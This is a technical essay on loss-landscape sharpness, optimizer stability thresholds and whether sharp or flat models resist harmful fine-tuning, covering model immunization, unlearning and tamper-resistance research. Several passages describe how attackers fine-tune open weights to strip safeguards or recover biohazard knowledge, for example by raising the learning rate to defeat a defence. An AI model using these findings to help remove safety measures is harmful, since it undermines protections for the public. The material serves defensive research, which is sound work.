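# Sharpness of the loss landscape, training stability and resistance to fine-tuning

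## What sharpness is and what it means to resist fine-tuning

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, to reduce the loss, which measures its errors. Sharpness is how strongly the loss curves around the current weights. A small change to the weights can raise the loss a lot in a sharp region but hardly affects it in a flat one. Sharpness also limits how large a step training can take before it overshoots.

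AI safety researchers care about sharpness because customers and outsiders often fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) after its developer has finished with it. This can give the model harmful abilities or remove its safeguards. Some researchers want to release deliberately sharp models, so that harmful fine-tuning becomes slow or unstable. Others want flat models, because a safeguard in a flat region should survive changes to the weights. Much of the apparent conflict arises because people use "sharpness" and "resistance" to mean different things.

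### A bowl with one steep direction

A model with only two weights, x and y, might have the loss L = ½(100x² + y²). Its graph is a bowl, steep along x and shallow along y, with its lowest point at x = y = 0. The gradient, (100x, y), lists the slope along each weight. It points uphill, so gradient descent multiplies it by a small number, the learning rate η, and subtracts the result from the weights. Each step turns x into (1 − 100η)x and y into (1 − η)y.

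With η = 0.01, x reaches zero in a single step, while y shrinks by 1% per step and needs about 460 steps to become a hundred times smaller. A larger learning rate would speed up y, but above η = 0.02 each step overshoots the minimum in x by more than the last, and the loss grows without bound. This limit, called the stability threshold, is 2 divided by the largest curvature, so the steep direction limits how fast y can shrink.

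The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describe how the slopes change as the weights move. For this bowl, it has 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are the directions that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalues are the amounts of stretch, which equal the curvatures along those directions. The eigenvectors for the bowl are the x and y axes, but in a real network each one mixes many weights. Sharpness here means the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian unless stated otherwise, so the bowl has sharpness 100.

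The Hessian's condition number is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. (A Hessian's singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues.) The bowl's condition number is 100. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) brought this ratio into the safety literature in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*. They use it to analyse model immunization, which means preparing a model before release so that it is hard to fine-tune on harmful tasks but stays useful for other tasks. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) sets out the classical bound behind this analysis. If the loss curves upward in every direction and gradient descent uses a fixed step size, the squared distance to the minimum after t steps is at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times the squared distance at the start, where κ is the condition number. With κ = 100, the bound guarantees only a 1% reduction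 in squared distance per step.

A high condition number weakens the guarantee of fast convergence, but it doesn't ensure that training will be slow. If training starts at x = 1, y = 0 with η = 0.01, it reaches the bottom of the bowl in one step, even though the condition number is 100. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* therefore treats a high condition number as necessary but not sufficient for slow optimization. In practice, large networks also have many directions with almost no curvature, so the smallest singular value can be close to zero and the condition number can be enormous in a model that trains well.

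### Estimating sharpness in a large network

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard workaround, which is to compute the product of the Hessian H with a chosen vector v without forming H itself. The dot product of the gradient with v is a single number, and differentiating that number with respect to the weights gives exactly Hv. This requires one more backpropagation, the backward pass through the network that computes a gradient.

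Power iteration then finds the top eigenvalue. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by the Hessian, rescales it to length one, and repeats. Ignoring the rescaling, the vector (1, 1) in the bowl becomes (100, 1), then (10,000, 1), and within a few rounds it points almost exactly along the steep direction. Each multiplication then stretches it by a factor close to 100, the top eigenvalue. The method finds the eigenvalue that is largest in absolute size, so, as *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment* (2024) points out, it occasionally returns a negative one, which corresponds to a direction in which the loss curves downward.

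This has been difficult for language models. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, explain that the fast attention routines in modern training software usually lack second derivatives, and that iterative solvers can need hundreds of rounds and may still fail to converge. Most earlier studies therefore stopped at around 10 million parameters. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, avoid second derivatives. They move the weights a small distance ε along v and compute the gradient, do the same in the opposite direction, and divide the difference by 2ε. This takes two ordinary gradient passes. They used it to run the Lanczos method, a more efficient relative of power iteration, on open models with up to 100 billion parameters. They give typical errors of order 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and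 10⁻² in the 16-bit format that much training uses.

Some proxies for sharpness take less compute. Kalra and colleagues take the step direction that the optimizer is about to use and search for the smallest learning rate at which that step would raise the loss. They define "critical sharpness" as two divided by this learning rate, and finding it usually takes five or six forward passes. On a quadratic loss under plain gradient descent, it equals an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by how much of the gradient lies along its direction. It therefore never exceeds the true sharpness and can be well below it. At the point x = 0.01, y = 1 of the bowl, the gradient is (1, 1) and the critical sharpness is 50.5, although the top eigenvalue is still 100. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) uses a different proxy, based on perturbing the weights, and checks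 it against the true top eigenvalue on the pre-training checkpoints of Pythia-14m, a very small language model. The two curves follow each other closely, but Pythia-14m is hundreds of times smaller than the models for which people need the proxy.

### Measures that can disagree

The top eigenvalue describes curvature at one point. Other measures of sharpness are based on how much the loss rises when the weights are moved some distance. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise within a radius ρ of the current weights, which sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is designed to reduce during training. Random-perturbation sharpness is the average rise after adding random noise to the weights.

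*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas that link these measures to the Hessian. In the simplest version, at a minimum and for small ρ, worst-case sharpness is about ½ρ² times the top eigenvalue. Under the same conditions, the random-perturbation measure, with noise of standard deviation ρ on each weight, is about ½ρ² times the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Away from a minimum, the worst-case measure mostly reflects the slope of the loss rather than its curvature.

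The top eigenvalue and the trace can rank networks in opposite orders. In a made-up example, two networks each have a million weights. Network A has one eigenvalue of 100 and the rest are zero, while all of network B's eigenvalues are 1. A is a hundred times sharper than B by the top eigenvalue, but B is ten thousand times sharper than A by the trace. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, prove that among equally good minima, penalizing sharpness in the worst direction favours the one with the smallest top eigenvalue, while penalizing average sharpness across directions favours the one with the smallest trace. In a toy problem with four weights, the two penalties lead to different minima.

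Real language models can also be flat or sharp depending on the direction in which their weights are moved. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved the weights of several models of 7 to 8 billion parameters along random directions and found wide regions, or basins, in which benchmark scores barely changed. They then searched for the most damaging direction, and a short move along it destroyed every ability they tested. Their "loss" is a benchmark score, where each answer is either right or wrong. The usual training loss, which depends on the probability the model gives to each word, changed smoothly and had no such flat region, so their basins are not directly comparable with Hessian measurements.

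Sharpness also depends on how a network's weights are scaled. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes the eigenvalues of the Hessian but none of the outputs. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore use adaptive sharpness, which cancels this effect by scaling each perturbation to the size of the weight it changes. The sensitivity to scale makes it harder to compare how well two models generalize, but it also offers a way to raise a model's sharpness without altering its behaviour.

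### Two settings for fine-tuning

The available defences depend on who does the fine-tuning and on whose computers. In one setting, a provider keeps the weights on its own servers and fine-tunes the model on data that customers upload. In the other, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone who downloads them can change them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on safeguards, sorts defences by setting. A provider can screen the data, add a safety term to the loss during fine-tuning, or repair the model afterwards. A developer who publishes the weights can do none of this and has to build in all the protection before release. Defences built in before release also work for a provider, which is one reason they attract so much research.

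Intent varies too. Hossain and colleagues distinguish malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which a developer adapts a model for a harmless purpose and unintentionally erodes its safeguards. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, similarly distinguish a "safety regime" without an adversary from a "security regime" with motivated attackers of varying skill and budget. They leave out attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch. I think of the distinction as a matter of choice over the training settings, since an honest customer will probably keep the default learning rate, but an attacker will try several.

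 The learning rate matters a great deal in what follows.

One example is unlearning, which is training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model. Relearning is the recovery of that knowledge by fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues tested unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. One version, unlearned with a method called ELM, started at 20% accuracy, no better than guessing, and rose to 67% after 20 steps of fine-tuning at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. Another, protected with a method called TAR, reached only 31% after 510 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. At 3 × 10⁻⁵ it reached 62% in about 66 steps, so testing only at the lower rate would have made the defence look successful.

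### Hard to teach, or hard to break

"Resistance to fine-tuning" has two meanings in this literature. The first is that a new task is hard to learn. Rosati and colleagues define resistance as the number of optimization steps that someone needs to fine-tune a model for a harmful purpose without degrading its original performance. Immunization aims for this kind of resistance. The second meaning is that an old behaviour is hard to lose, even if the model learns the new task easily.

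Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, measure learning by the fine-tuned model's loss on the fine-tuning data, and forgetting by its loss on the original pre-training data. They fine-tune each model at many learning rates and compare models that have learned the new task equally well. This matters because a model fine-tuned with a tiny learning rate forgets little simply because it learns little.

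They also give an approximation for forgetting. After long pre-training the gradient of the pre-training loss is small, so if fine-tuning moves the weights by a vector Δ, the pre-training loss rises by about

½ × (length of Δ)² × (curvature of the pre-training loss along Δ).

In the bowl, a move of length 1 raises the loss by 50 along x and by 0.5 along y, though the sharpness is 100 in both cases. Forgetting depends on the curvature in the direction that fine-tuning takes, and the top eigenvalue gives only the worst case. The approximation also holds only for small moves, as Watts and colleagues acknowledge.

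The relevant meaning depends on the safeguard. If a model has the knowledge to answer a dangerous question but refuses, the refusal is an existing behaviour that has to be hard to remove. If the developer has removed the knowledge, it has to be hard to relearn. Attackers also need to keep the model capable, since a model that complies with every request but can no longer reason is of little use to them. Hossain and colleagues therefore select the most harmful result among attacks that lower the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%.

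### Every loss has its own sharpness

A loss depends on the data used to compute it, so the same weights have one Hessian for the pre-training text, another for examples of safe refusals, and another for the harmful task an attacker has in mind. The loss can therefore be sharp on one of these datasets and flat on another.

Kalra and colleagues measured something close to this on a single checkpoint of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. They computed an update from one dataset and found the smallest learning rate at which that update would raise the loss on another. The relative critical sharpness is two divided by that learning rate. When the update came mostly from mathematics data, the relative critical sharpness for the pre-training loss was about ten times higher than for the other tasks they examined. This value fell as they mixed more pre-training text into the update. They kept the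 weights fixed throughout and varied only the data used to compute the update.

So when we call a model sharp, we need to specify which loss is sharp, because the consequences differ. A sharp harmful-task loss forces the attacker to use a small learning rate and may slow the attack, which is the argument for sharpness as a defence. A sharp safety loss means that a small change to the weights can remove the safeguards, which is the argument for flatness. A sharp pre-training loss makes general abilities fragile, which hurts both honest customers and attackers.

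Correlations alone cannot show whether a sharper loss protects a model or makes it easier to break. In *No Free Efficiency*, Liu, Sakuma and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with more efficient methods had sharper loss geometry and were more vulnerable to adversarial and privacy attacks. They also found that language models trained with simplified reinforcement learning forgot more when fine-tuned. These results are consistent with the view that flatness protects models. But the language model comparisons were between whole training pipelines, which differ in many ways besides sharpness, and most of the attacks do not change the weights, whereas fine-tuning does. Stronger evidence would come from experiments that change the sharpness of a specified loss, keep the rest of the training as similar as possible, and then fine-tune the model at a range of learning rates.

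## The theory of curvature, learning rate and update size

The arguments for sharp models and for flat ones both start by approximating the loss near the current weights as a quadratic function, like the bowl described earlier. On a quadratic, we can calculate exactly what gradient descent will do. This gives a limit on the learning rate and an estimate of how much damage a change to the weights causes. Both results also apply, with changes, to the optimizers that people use for fine-tuning.

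### Where the stability threshold comes from

Along a direction with curvature λ, a quadratic loss has the form ½λe², where e is the error, or distance from the lowest point. The slope is λe, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate η subtracts ηλe from the error, leaving (1 − ηλ)e. After t steps, the error is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its starting value.

On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is below 1, the error shrinks steadily without changing sign. If ηλ is exactly 1, the error vanishes in a single step. Between 1 and 2, the weights overshoot the minimum at each step but land closer to it each time. Above 2, they overshoot and land farther away each time. With λ = 100, a learning rate of 0.019 gives a factor of −0.9 and the error shrinks, while 0.021 gives −1.1 and the error grows more than a hundredfold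 in 50 steps. Gradient descent therefore diverges once λ exceeds 2/η, the stability threshold.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, extend this to many weights. The error along each eigenvector of the Hessian evolves separately, as in a one-dimensional problem, so the whole run diverges if the curvature along even one eigenvector is above the threshold. In their example, the curvatures are 20 and 1, so the learning rate η must be below 0.1. Both components of the error shrink at η = 0.09, but at 0.11 the component with curvature 20 diverges while the other still converges.

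### The descent lemma

For losses that aren't quadratic, the classical result is the descent lemma. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, state it for a loss whose sharpness is at most ℓ everywhere. One step of gradient descent then lowers the loss by at least

½η(2 − ηℓ) × (length of the gradient)².

Moving down the slope lowers the loss by η times the squared gradient length, while the upward curvature adds back at most ½ℓη² times that squared length. The guaranteed drop is largest at η = 1/ℓ and falls to zero at η = 2/ℓ. At the point x = 0.01, y = 1 of the bowl, where ℓ = 100, the lemma guarantees a drop of at least 0.01 for η = 0.01. The actual drop is about 0.015, because the curvature along y is far below ℓ.

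The lemma assumes plain gradient descent, with the gradient computed over the whole dataset. It also requires the sharpness to stay at or below ℓ along the entire step, and measuring the sharpness only at the starting point can't establish that. *Can Stability Be Detrimental?* (Wang and Roberts, 2024) states the lemma for convex losses, which never curve downward, but the version from Damian and colleagues doesn't require convexity.

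When the learning rate is above 2/ℓ, gradient descent is no longer guaranteed to reduce the loss at each step, but it may not diverge. It does diverge on a quadratic whose sharpness is ℓ, but a neural network's loss often keeps falling over time while its sharpness stays near 2 divided by the learning rate, a regime known as the edge of stability.

At the best learning rate, the guaranteed drop is the squared gradient length divided by 2ℓ. Raising the sharpness therefore weakens the guarantee for someone who fine-tunes the model, and so does putting the model on a plateau, a region where the gradient is small. A hundredfold rise in ℓ and a tenfold cut in the gradient each reduce the guaranteed drop by a factor of 100. But a model on a plateau doesn't have to be sharp, so a larger learning rate may be enough to move it off the plateau.

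### How a steep direction slows a shallow one

In the bowl with curvatures of 100 and 1, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 took one step to remove the error along the steep direction and about 460 to remove 99% of the error along the shallow one. If the steep curvature rises to 10,000 and the other stays at 1, the learning rate has to stay below 0.0002. At 0.0001, the steep direction still takes one step, but each step leaves 99.99% of the error along the shallow direction, so removing 99% of it takes about 46,000 steps. Moving the learning rate closer to the threshold can at most halve that number.

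The delay comes from the gap between the two curvatures. If the shallow curvature also rises a hundredfold, to 100, then a learning rate of 0.0001 brings the number of steps back down to 460. Multiplying an entire loss by 100 makes it a hundred times sharper, but the attacker can cancel this by dividing the learning rate by 100.

### How far the weights can move

The learning rate limits the size of each step, but lasting damage to a model depends on where its weights end up. At a minimum of the loss, the slope is zero, so a move of length d along a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by about ½λd². If a developer can accept a rise of 0.5, the weights can move 0.1 along a direction with curvature 100, but only 0.01 along one with curvature 10,000. A hundredfold rise in curvature cuts the acceptable move tenfold, but it cuts the largest stable learning rate a hundredfold.

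Fine-tuning changes many weights at once. If Δ is the total change, the full expansion behind the estimate of forgetting from Watts and colleagues is

new loss ≈ old loss + (gradient · Δ) + ½ΔᵀHΔ.

The last term adds up a contribution from each of the Hessian's eigenvectors. It equals ½(λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …), where c₁ is the distance moved along the first eigenvector, c₂ the distance along the second, and so on. In the original bowl, starting from the bottom, a change of 0.1 in x and 1 in y raises the loss by ½(100 × 0.01 + 1 × 1) = 1. Half of this increase comes from x, although y changed ten times as much.

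Their estimate leaves out the gradient term, and how small the gradient must be to justify this depends on the length of the move. The slope's contribution grows in proportion to the length, and the curvature's grows with its square, so a slight slope can matter more than the curvature when the move is very short. With a slope of 0.1 and a curvature of 1 along Δ, the two contributions are equal at a length of 0.2. I would be more careful about dropping the gradient for a safety loss, because a short round of safety training may end well before the gradient becomes small.

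Small steps alone don't protect a model, because Δ is the total update over the whole fine-tuning run. One step of length 0.01 along a direction with curvature 100 raises the loss by 0.005. Ten such steps in the same direction raise it by 0.5, a hundred times as much. If the steps point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the loss rises roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

### Delay and damage

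These two results explain why sharpness in one loss can help a defender while sharpness in another can hurt. Suppose the loss on a harmful task has a steep direction and a shallow one, and learning the task requires the weight along the shallow direction, y, to move by 1. The released model is at a minimum of its safety loss, which has curvature c along y. For simplicity, suppose also that movement in the steep direction does no damage.

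An attacker who finishes the task raises the safety loss by ½c, and the steepness of the other direction affects only how long this takes. For example, with c = 1, a curvature of 100 in the steep direction and a learning rate of 0.01, y moves 0.99 in 460 steps and the safety loss rises by about 0.49. With a curvature of 10,000 and a learning rate of 0.0001, y moves only 0.045 in the same number of steps and the safety loss rises by about 0.001. It takes 46,000 steps for the safety loss to rise as much as in the first case.

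Raising c makes every move along y more harmful but leaves the attacker's learning rate unchanged. If a developer raises the steep curvature to 10,000 and c to 100, the safety loss rises by only 0.1 in the first 460 steps, but by about 50 if the attacker continues to the end. In this toy problem, a sharp harmful-task loss delays the damage, which helps against an attacker with a limited number of steps, while a sharp safety loss makes the eventual damage worse.

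### Momentum

Plain gradient descent is a poor model of what an attacker would run. Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous update to each new one, which changes both the stability threshold and how much unequal curvature slows training.

The stability threshold for Polyak momentum, the standard version, follows from a short calculation. At the threshold, the error alternates between +1 and −1 forever. When it is at +1, the previous move was +2 and the next must be −2. Momentum contributes 2β to that next move and the gradient contributes −ηλ, so −2 = 2β − ηλ, which gives λ = (2 + 2β)/η. Nesterov momentum measures the gradient after adding the momentum, at 1 + 2β instead of 1. The slope there is 1 + 2β times as steep, so the threshold falls to λ = (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η). Both results match the thresholds that Cohen and colleagues prove. With η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, the limit on sharpness is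 200 for plain gradient descent, 380 for Polyak momentum and about 136 for Nesterov momentum.

The effect on speed is larger. If we tune the learning rate and Polyak momentum for each bowl, the error in the shallow direction falls by 99% in about 33 steps when the steep curvature is 100, and in about 330 when it is 10,000. This hundredfold increase in curvature multiplies the number of steps by only 10, compared with 100 for plain gradient descent.

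### Adam

People usually fine-tune language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. The matrix holding these divisors is the preconditioner P. The relevant curvature is the preconditioned sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2).

*Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out that with the preconditioner frozen, Adam is just preconditioned gradient descent with its own form of momentum. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the resulting threshold for the preconditioned sharpness as

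(2/η) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

where β₁ is Adam's momentum setting. At the common value of 0.9 this is 38/η, the level at which *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) reports that full-batch training with Adam typically settles. The factor is so much larger than for Polyak momentum mainly because Adam multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β₁, or 0.1, before adding it to the running average.

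At a fine-tuning learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the threshold is 3.8 million. It can't be compared with the raw sharpness, because Adam often divides by gradients far smaller than 1. Dividing by gradients of around 10⁻⁴, for instance, multiplies the curvature by 10,000.

Adam can cancel some kinds of sharpness entirely. At the point x = 1, y = 1 of the bowl, the gradients are 100 and 1. If Adam's averages also have those values, the preconditioned curvatures are 100/100 and 1/1, and the steep direction no longer limits the learning rate for the shallow one. This works because each direction corresponds to a single weight. If the steep direction mixes the two weights equally, their gradients may be of similar size, so Adam scales both weights alike and most of the hundredfold difference in curvature remains. Multiplying the whole loss by 100 has almost no effect on Adam, since the gradients and the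 Hessian grow by the same factor.

High raw sharpness is weak evidence that a model will resist fine-tuning with Adam. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* notes that raw sharpness can keep rising while the preconditioned sharpness stays at its limit. That limit assumes a frozen preconditioner, but in a real run a burst of large gradients raises Adam's divisors and shortens the steps that follow.

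AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that weight decay adds its coefficient to every preconditioned curvature. They mostly use a coefficient of 0.1, which is negligible next to thresholds in the thousands or millions.

### Minibatches

The thresholds so far assume that each step uses the whole dataset. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples, and the simplest method that does this is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Curvature differs between batches, and this variation alone can cause instability.

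Variation in curvature between batches can make training unstable at a learning rate that the average curvature would allow. Suppose that half of all batches have a curvature of 20 along some direction and half have 180. The average is 100, which gives a learning rate limit of 2/100, or 0.02. At a learning rate of 0.015, the error is multiplied by 0.7 on the first kind of batch and by −1.7 on the second, so the squared error grows by 69% per step on average. The true limit in this example is about 0.012. Cai and colleagues give a general threshold, which differs from 2 divided by the top eigenvalue because it includes a term for the variation between batch Hessians.

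Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, derive a limit that involves the batch size B directly. They show that if SGD is to stay near a minimum, the Hessian H there must satisfy

‖H‖_F ≤ (1/η) × √(B/μ₀).

The left side is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The constant μ₀ measures how strongly the gradient noise concentrates in steep directions, and it was near 1 in many of the paper's small experiments. The proof relies on a feedback loop in which noise pushes the weights up the steep directions, which raises the loss, and the higher loss makes the noise stronger. Each step multiplies the expected loss by at least μ₀η²‖H‖_F²/B, so if this factor exceeds 1, SGD leaves the minimum exponentially fast.

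Because the stability limit for SGD applies to the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, moderate curvature in many directions matters. A Hessian with one eigenvalue of 100 and ten thousand eigenvalues of 5 has a Frobenius norm of about 510. With η = 0.01, full-batch gradient descent is stable because the top eigenvalue of 100 is below the limit of 2/η = 200. SGD with a batch size of 16 and μ₀ = 1 has a Frobenius norm limit of 400, so the expected loss grows by at least 60% per step. A batch size of 64 raises that limit to 800. An attacker can therefore relax the SGD constraint by using larger batches or a lower learning rate, though the full-batch limit on the top eigenvalue still applies.

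Wu and colleagues tested the escape by finding minima with full-batch gradient descent and then switching to SGD at the same learning rate. The loss rose sharply within about 10 steps, in both small networks and larger image classifiers. The theorem assumes a squared-error loss and a minimum that fits every training example perfectly, where the gradient noise disappears. Language models use a different loss and don't normally reach zero loss on their training text, so the formula is at best a rough guide to how batch size and learning rate trade off for them. Satisfying the formula is also necessary for a minimum to be stable but doesn't guarantee it.

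Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) point out in *Edge of Stochastic Stability* that SGD at a fixed learning rate always oscillates, even in a flat region, because the gradient differs from batch to batch. Oscillation alone therefore doesn't show that a run has reached its stability limit. To find out whether noise or curvature is the cause, they raise the learning rate or shrink the batch. Oscillation caused by noise grows somewhat and settles again, while oscillation caused by curvature drives the weights out of the region. They also propose a different measure for SGD, batch sharpness, which is the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, weighted by the squared length of the gradient. They prove that, on a quadratic, the oscillations become unstable when batch sharpness exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate.

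### Where the quadratic picture breaks down

A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, so once gradient descent crosses the threshold it can only diverge. In a real network, the bouncing can reduce the curvature. A toy example is the loss ½sx², where x and s are both weights and s is the curvature along x. The slope with respect to s is ½x², which is positive whenever x isn't zero, so gradient descent keeps lowering s. Suppose x starts at 1 and s at 210, with η = 0.01, which puts s just above the threshold of 200. At first x changes sign at each step and grows in size by about 10%, while s hardly moves. Once x reaches a size of 10, each step lowers s by about 0.5. Soon s falls below 200 and the bouncing dies down.

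Damian and colleagues show that this mechanism is general. When the weights oscillate along the steepest direction, the cubic term of the loss, which a quadratic approximation leaves out, pushes them towards lower sharpness. Their analysis covers full-batch gradient descent with one unstable direction at a time. Where it applies, an attacker who sets the learning rate too high may move the model to a flatter region where that rate works, rather than ruin it, and a defence that relies on sharpness has to account for this.

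Negative curvature makes the quadratic model diverge however small the steps are. If the loss curves downward along some direction with λ = −1, the factor 1 − ηλ becomes 1 + η, which is above 1 for every positive learning rate. Cai and colleagues found that this happens throughout language model pre-training, in models of up to 787 million parameters. When they replaced the real loss at a checkpoint with its quadratic approximation and continued training, the approximation diverged at every learning rate, while the real training run stayed stable. After the warm-up phase at the start of training, the strongest negative curvature was typically less than a tenth of the strongest positive curvature, but that was still enough to cause divergence. The estimate ½ΔᵀHΔ also fails along such a direction, because it predicts that the loss will fall without limit.

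The steep directions can also rotate. Wang and Roberts tracked the sharpest eigenvectors of a small image classifier and found that they rotated away from their earlier orientations during bursts of instability. When the researchers cut the learning rate partway through, the rotation reversed. A fixed quadratic has fixed eigenvectors, so it can't represent this rotation.

For fine-tuning, the most serious limitation is probably that a model with good safeguards starts far from any minimum of the harmful-task loss. The Hessian at the released weights describes only the beginning of the path towards such a minimum. A developer can make the loss very sharp at the released weights, but the stability threshold there stops applying once the attacker's weights reach a flatter region.

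## The theoretical case for sharpness as a defence, and its limits

If curvature limits how fast a model can learn, a developer could try to slow harmful fine-tuning by making the loss on harmful tasks sharply curved before releasing the model. Zheng and colleagues worked out this idea for linear models, where the Hessian has a simple formula. Rosati and colleagues extended it to large networks by linking the sharpness of the loss to the model's weight matrices. Both arguments rest on bounds on the speed of gradient descent, but these bounds guarantee less than they first appear to.

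### Immunizing a linear model

Zheng and colleagues split a model into two parts. A feature extractor θ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into an answer. The attacker freezes θ and trains only w on the harmful data, a cheap kind of fine-tuning known as linear probing. Both parts are plain matrix multiplications, and the loss is the squared error. The Hessian of the attacker's loss with respect to w is then

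θᵀKθ,

where K is a matrix that records how much the harmful inputs vary in each direction. The developer can't change K but does choose θ, and so has some control over how the attacker's loss curves.

A model counts as immunized if it meets three conditions. On the harmful task, the Hessian's condition number must be much larger than it would be if the attacker trained a classifier on the raw inputs. On the useful task, the condition number must be no larger than it would be with the raw inputs. The model must also do about as well on the useful task as it would without immunization. In a linear model, the third condition holds if θ is invertible, because the classifier can compensate for whatever θ does. The attacker's classifier can compensate too, so immunization slows learning of the harmful task but doesn't limit how well the attacker can eventually perform it.

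Suppose the inputs have two features. K has 1 and 100 on its diagonal for the useful task, and 100 and 1 for the harmful task, so both condition numbers (κ) start at 100. If θ multiplies the first feature by 10, the useful Hessian has 100 and 100 on its diagonal, and the harmful one has 10,000 and 1. The useful task's condition number falls to 1, so gradient descent can finish in one step, while the harmful task's rises to 10,000. Under the classical convergence bound, (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ, up to 37% of the squared distance to the harmful optimum can remain after 10,000 steps.

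How much a developer can achieve depends on the two datasets. Each direction in the input has a ratio, which is the variation in the harmful data divided by the variation in the useful data. If r is the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest, the harmful task's condition number can be at most r times the useful task's, whatever θ the developer picks. In the example the extreme ratios are 100 and 0.01, so r is 10,000, and the chosen θ reaches this limit. If the two datasets vary in the same way, r is 1 and the two tasks always have the same condition number.

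Zheng and colleagues describe this dependence in terms of angles. They point out that if the main directions of variation in the two datasets line up perfectly, in order of size, no θ can both maximize the harmful condition number and minimize the useful one. Immunization is still possible in some of these cases. For example, if K is diagonal, with entries 100 and 1 for the useful task and 2 and 1 for the harmful task, the directions line up, but multiplying the second feature by 10 lowers the useful condition number from 100 to 1 and raises the harmful one from 2 to 50.

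With a squared error, the curvature θᵀKθ depends only on the inputs in the harmful dataset, not on the answers. In this setting, a θ that slows learning to comply with a set of dangerous requests slows learning to refuse them by the same amount. In the linear theory, θ can therefore slow learning on one topic more than on another, but it can't slow learning of bad answers more than good answers on the same topic.

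### Training for a bad condition number

To find a suitable θ, Zheng and colleagues add two penalties, or regularizers, to the ordinary training loss. When the Hessian has full rank, the penalty for the useful task is

½ × (largest squared singular value − mean squared singular value),

which is zero when all the singular values are equal. The penalty for the harmful task is

1 ÷ [½ × (mean squared singular value − smallest squared singular value)],

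which shrinks as the smallest singular value falls away from the others. For singular values of 10 and 1, the penalties are 24.75 and about 0.04.

Multiplying every singular value by ten leaves the condition number unchanged but cuts the harmful-task penalty by a factor of 100. The result that ties this penalty to the condition number therefore holds only while the largest singular value stays bounded.

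A gradient step on either penalty, multiplied by the inverse of K, changes the Hessian's singular values but not its singular vectors, so a small enough step provably improves the condition number in the intended direction. The proof requires the largest singular value of the useful Hessian, or the smallest of the harmful one, to be unique. It also covers each penalty only on its own. In practice the developer applies both together with the ordinary loss, and the updates can interfere with each other, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. They also tried the method on deep image classifiers, which the proof doesn't cover.

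An attacker could solve a linear least-squares problem directly, without gradient descent. The linear setting is best read as a simple model of what might happen in a larger network, where no direct solution exists.

### From weight matrices to sharpness

Rosati and colleagues consider several ways to slow an attacker. A developer could trap the model in a poor local minimum, but such minima are rare in deep networks and hard to find, and noisy training can escape them. A developer could also move the model far from any weights that solve the harmful task, but a pre-trained model usually starts close to good weights for a new task, and methods that try to increase this distance haven't worked well. The remaining option is to increase the curvature of the loss landscape.

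Their step counts depend on the smoothness constant ℓ, the limit on sharpness that appears in the descent lemma. For plain gradient descent the count is

(ℓd/ε)²,

where d is the distance from the starting weights to a point where the gradient vanishes, and ε is the gradient length at which training counts as finished. For Nesterov's accelerated method on a convex loss, it is

√(2ℓd²/ε) − 1,

where ε is now the acceptable gap to the lowest loss. A hundredfold increase in ℓ multiplies the first count by 10,000 and the second by about 10.

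The first count exaggerates the effect of curvature. An earlier line of the same proof gives 2ℓ × (starting loss − lowest loss)/ε², which grows only in proportion to ℓ. The ℓ² in the first count comes from replacing the difference in loss with its largest possible value, ½ℓd². If a developer raises the curvature without changing what the model computes, the difference in loss stays the same, and a hundredfold increase in ℓ multiplies the count by 100.

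A more serious problem is that the proofs show this many steps are enough, without showing that an attacker needs this many. No method that uses only gradients can improve on Nesterov's rate across all smooth convex losses, but this means only that some losses are that hard, and a particular model's harmful-task loss may not be one of them.

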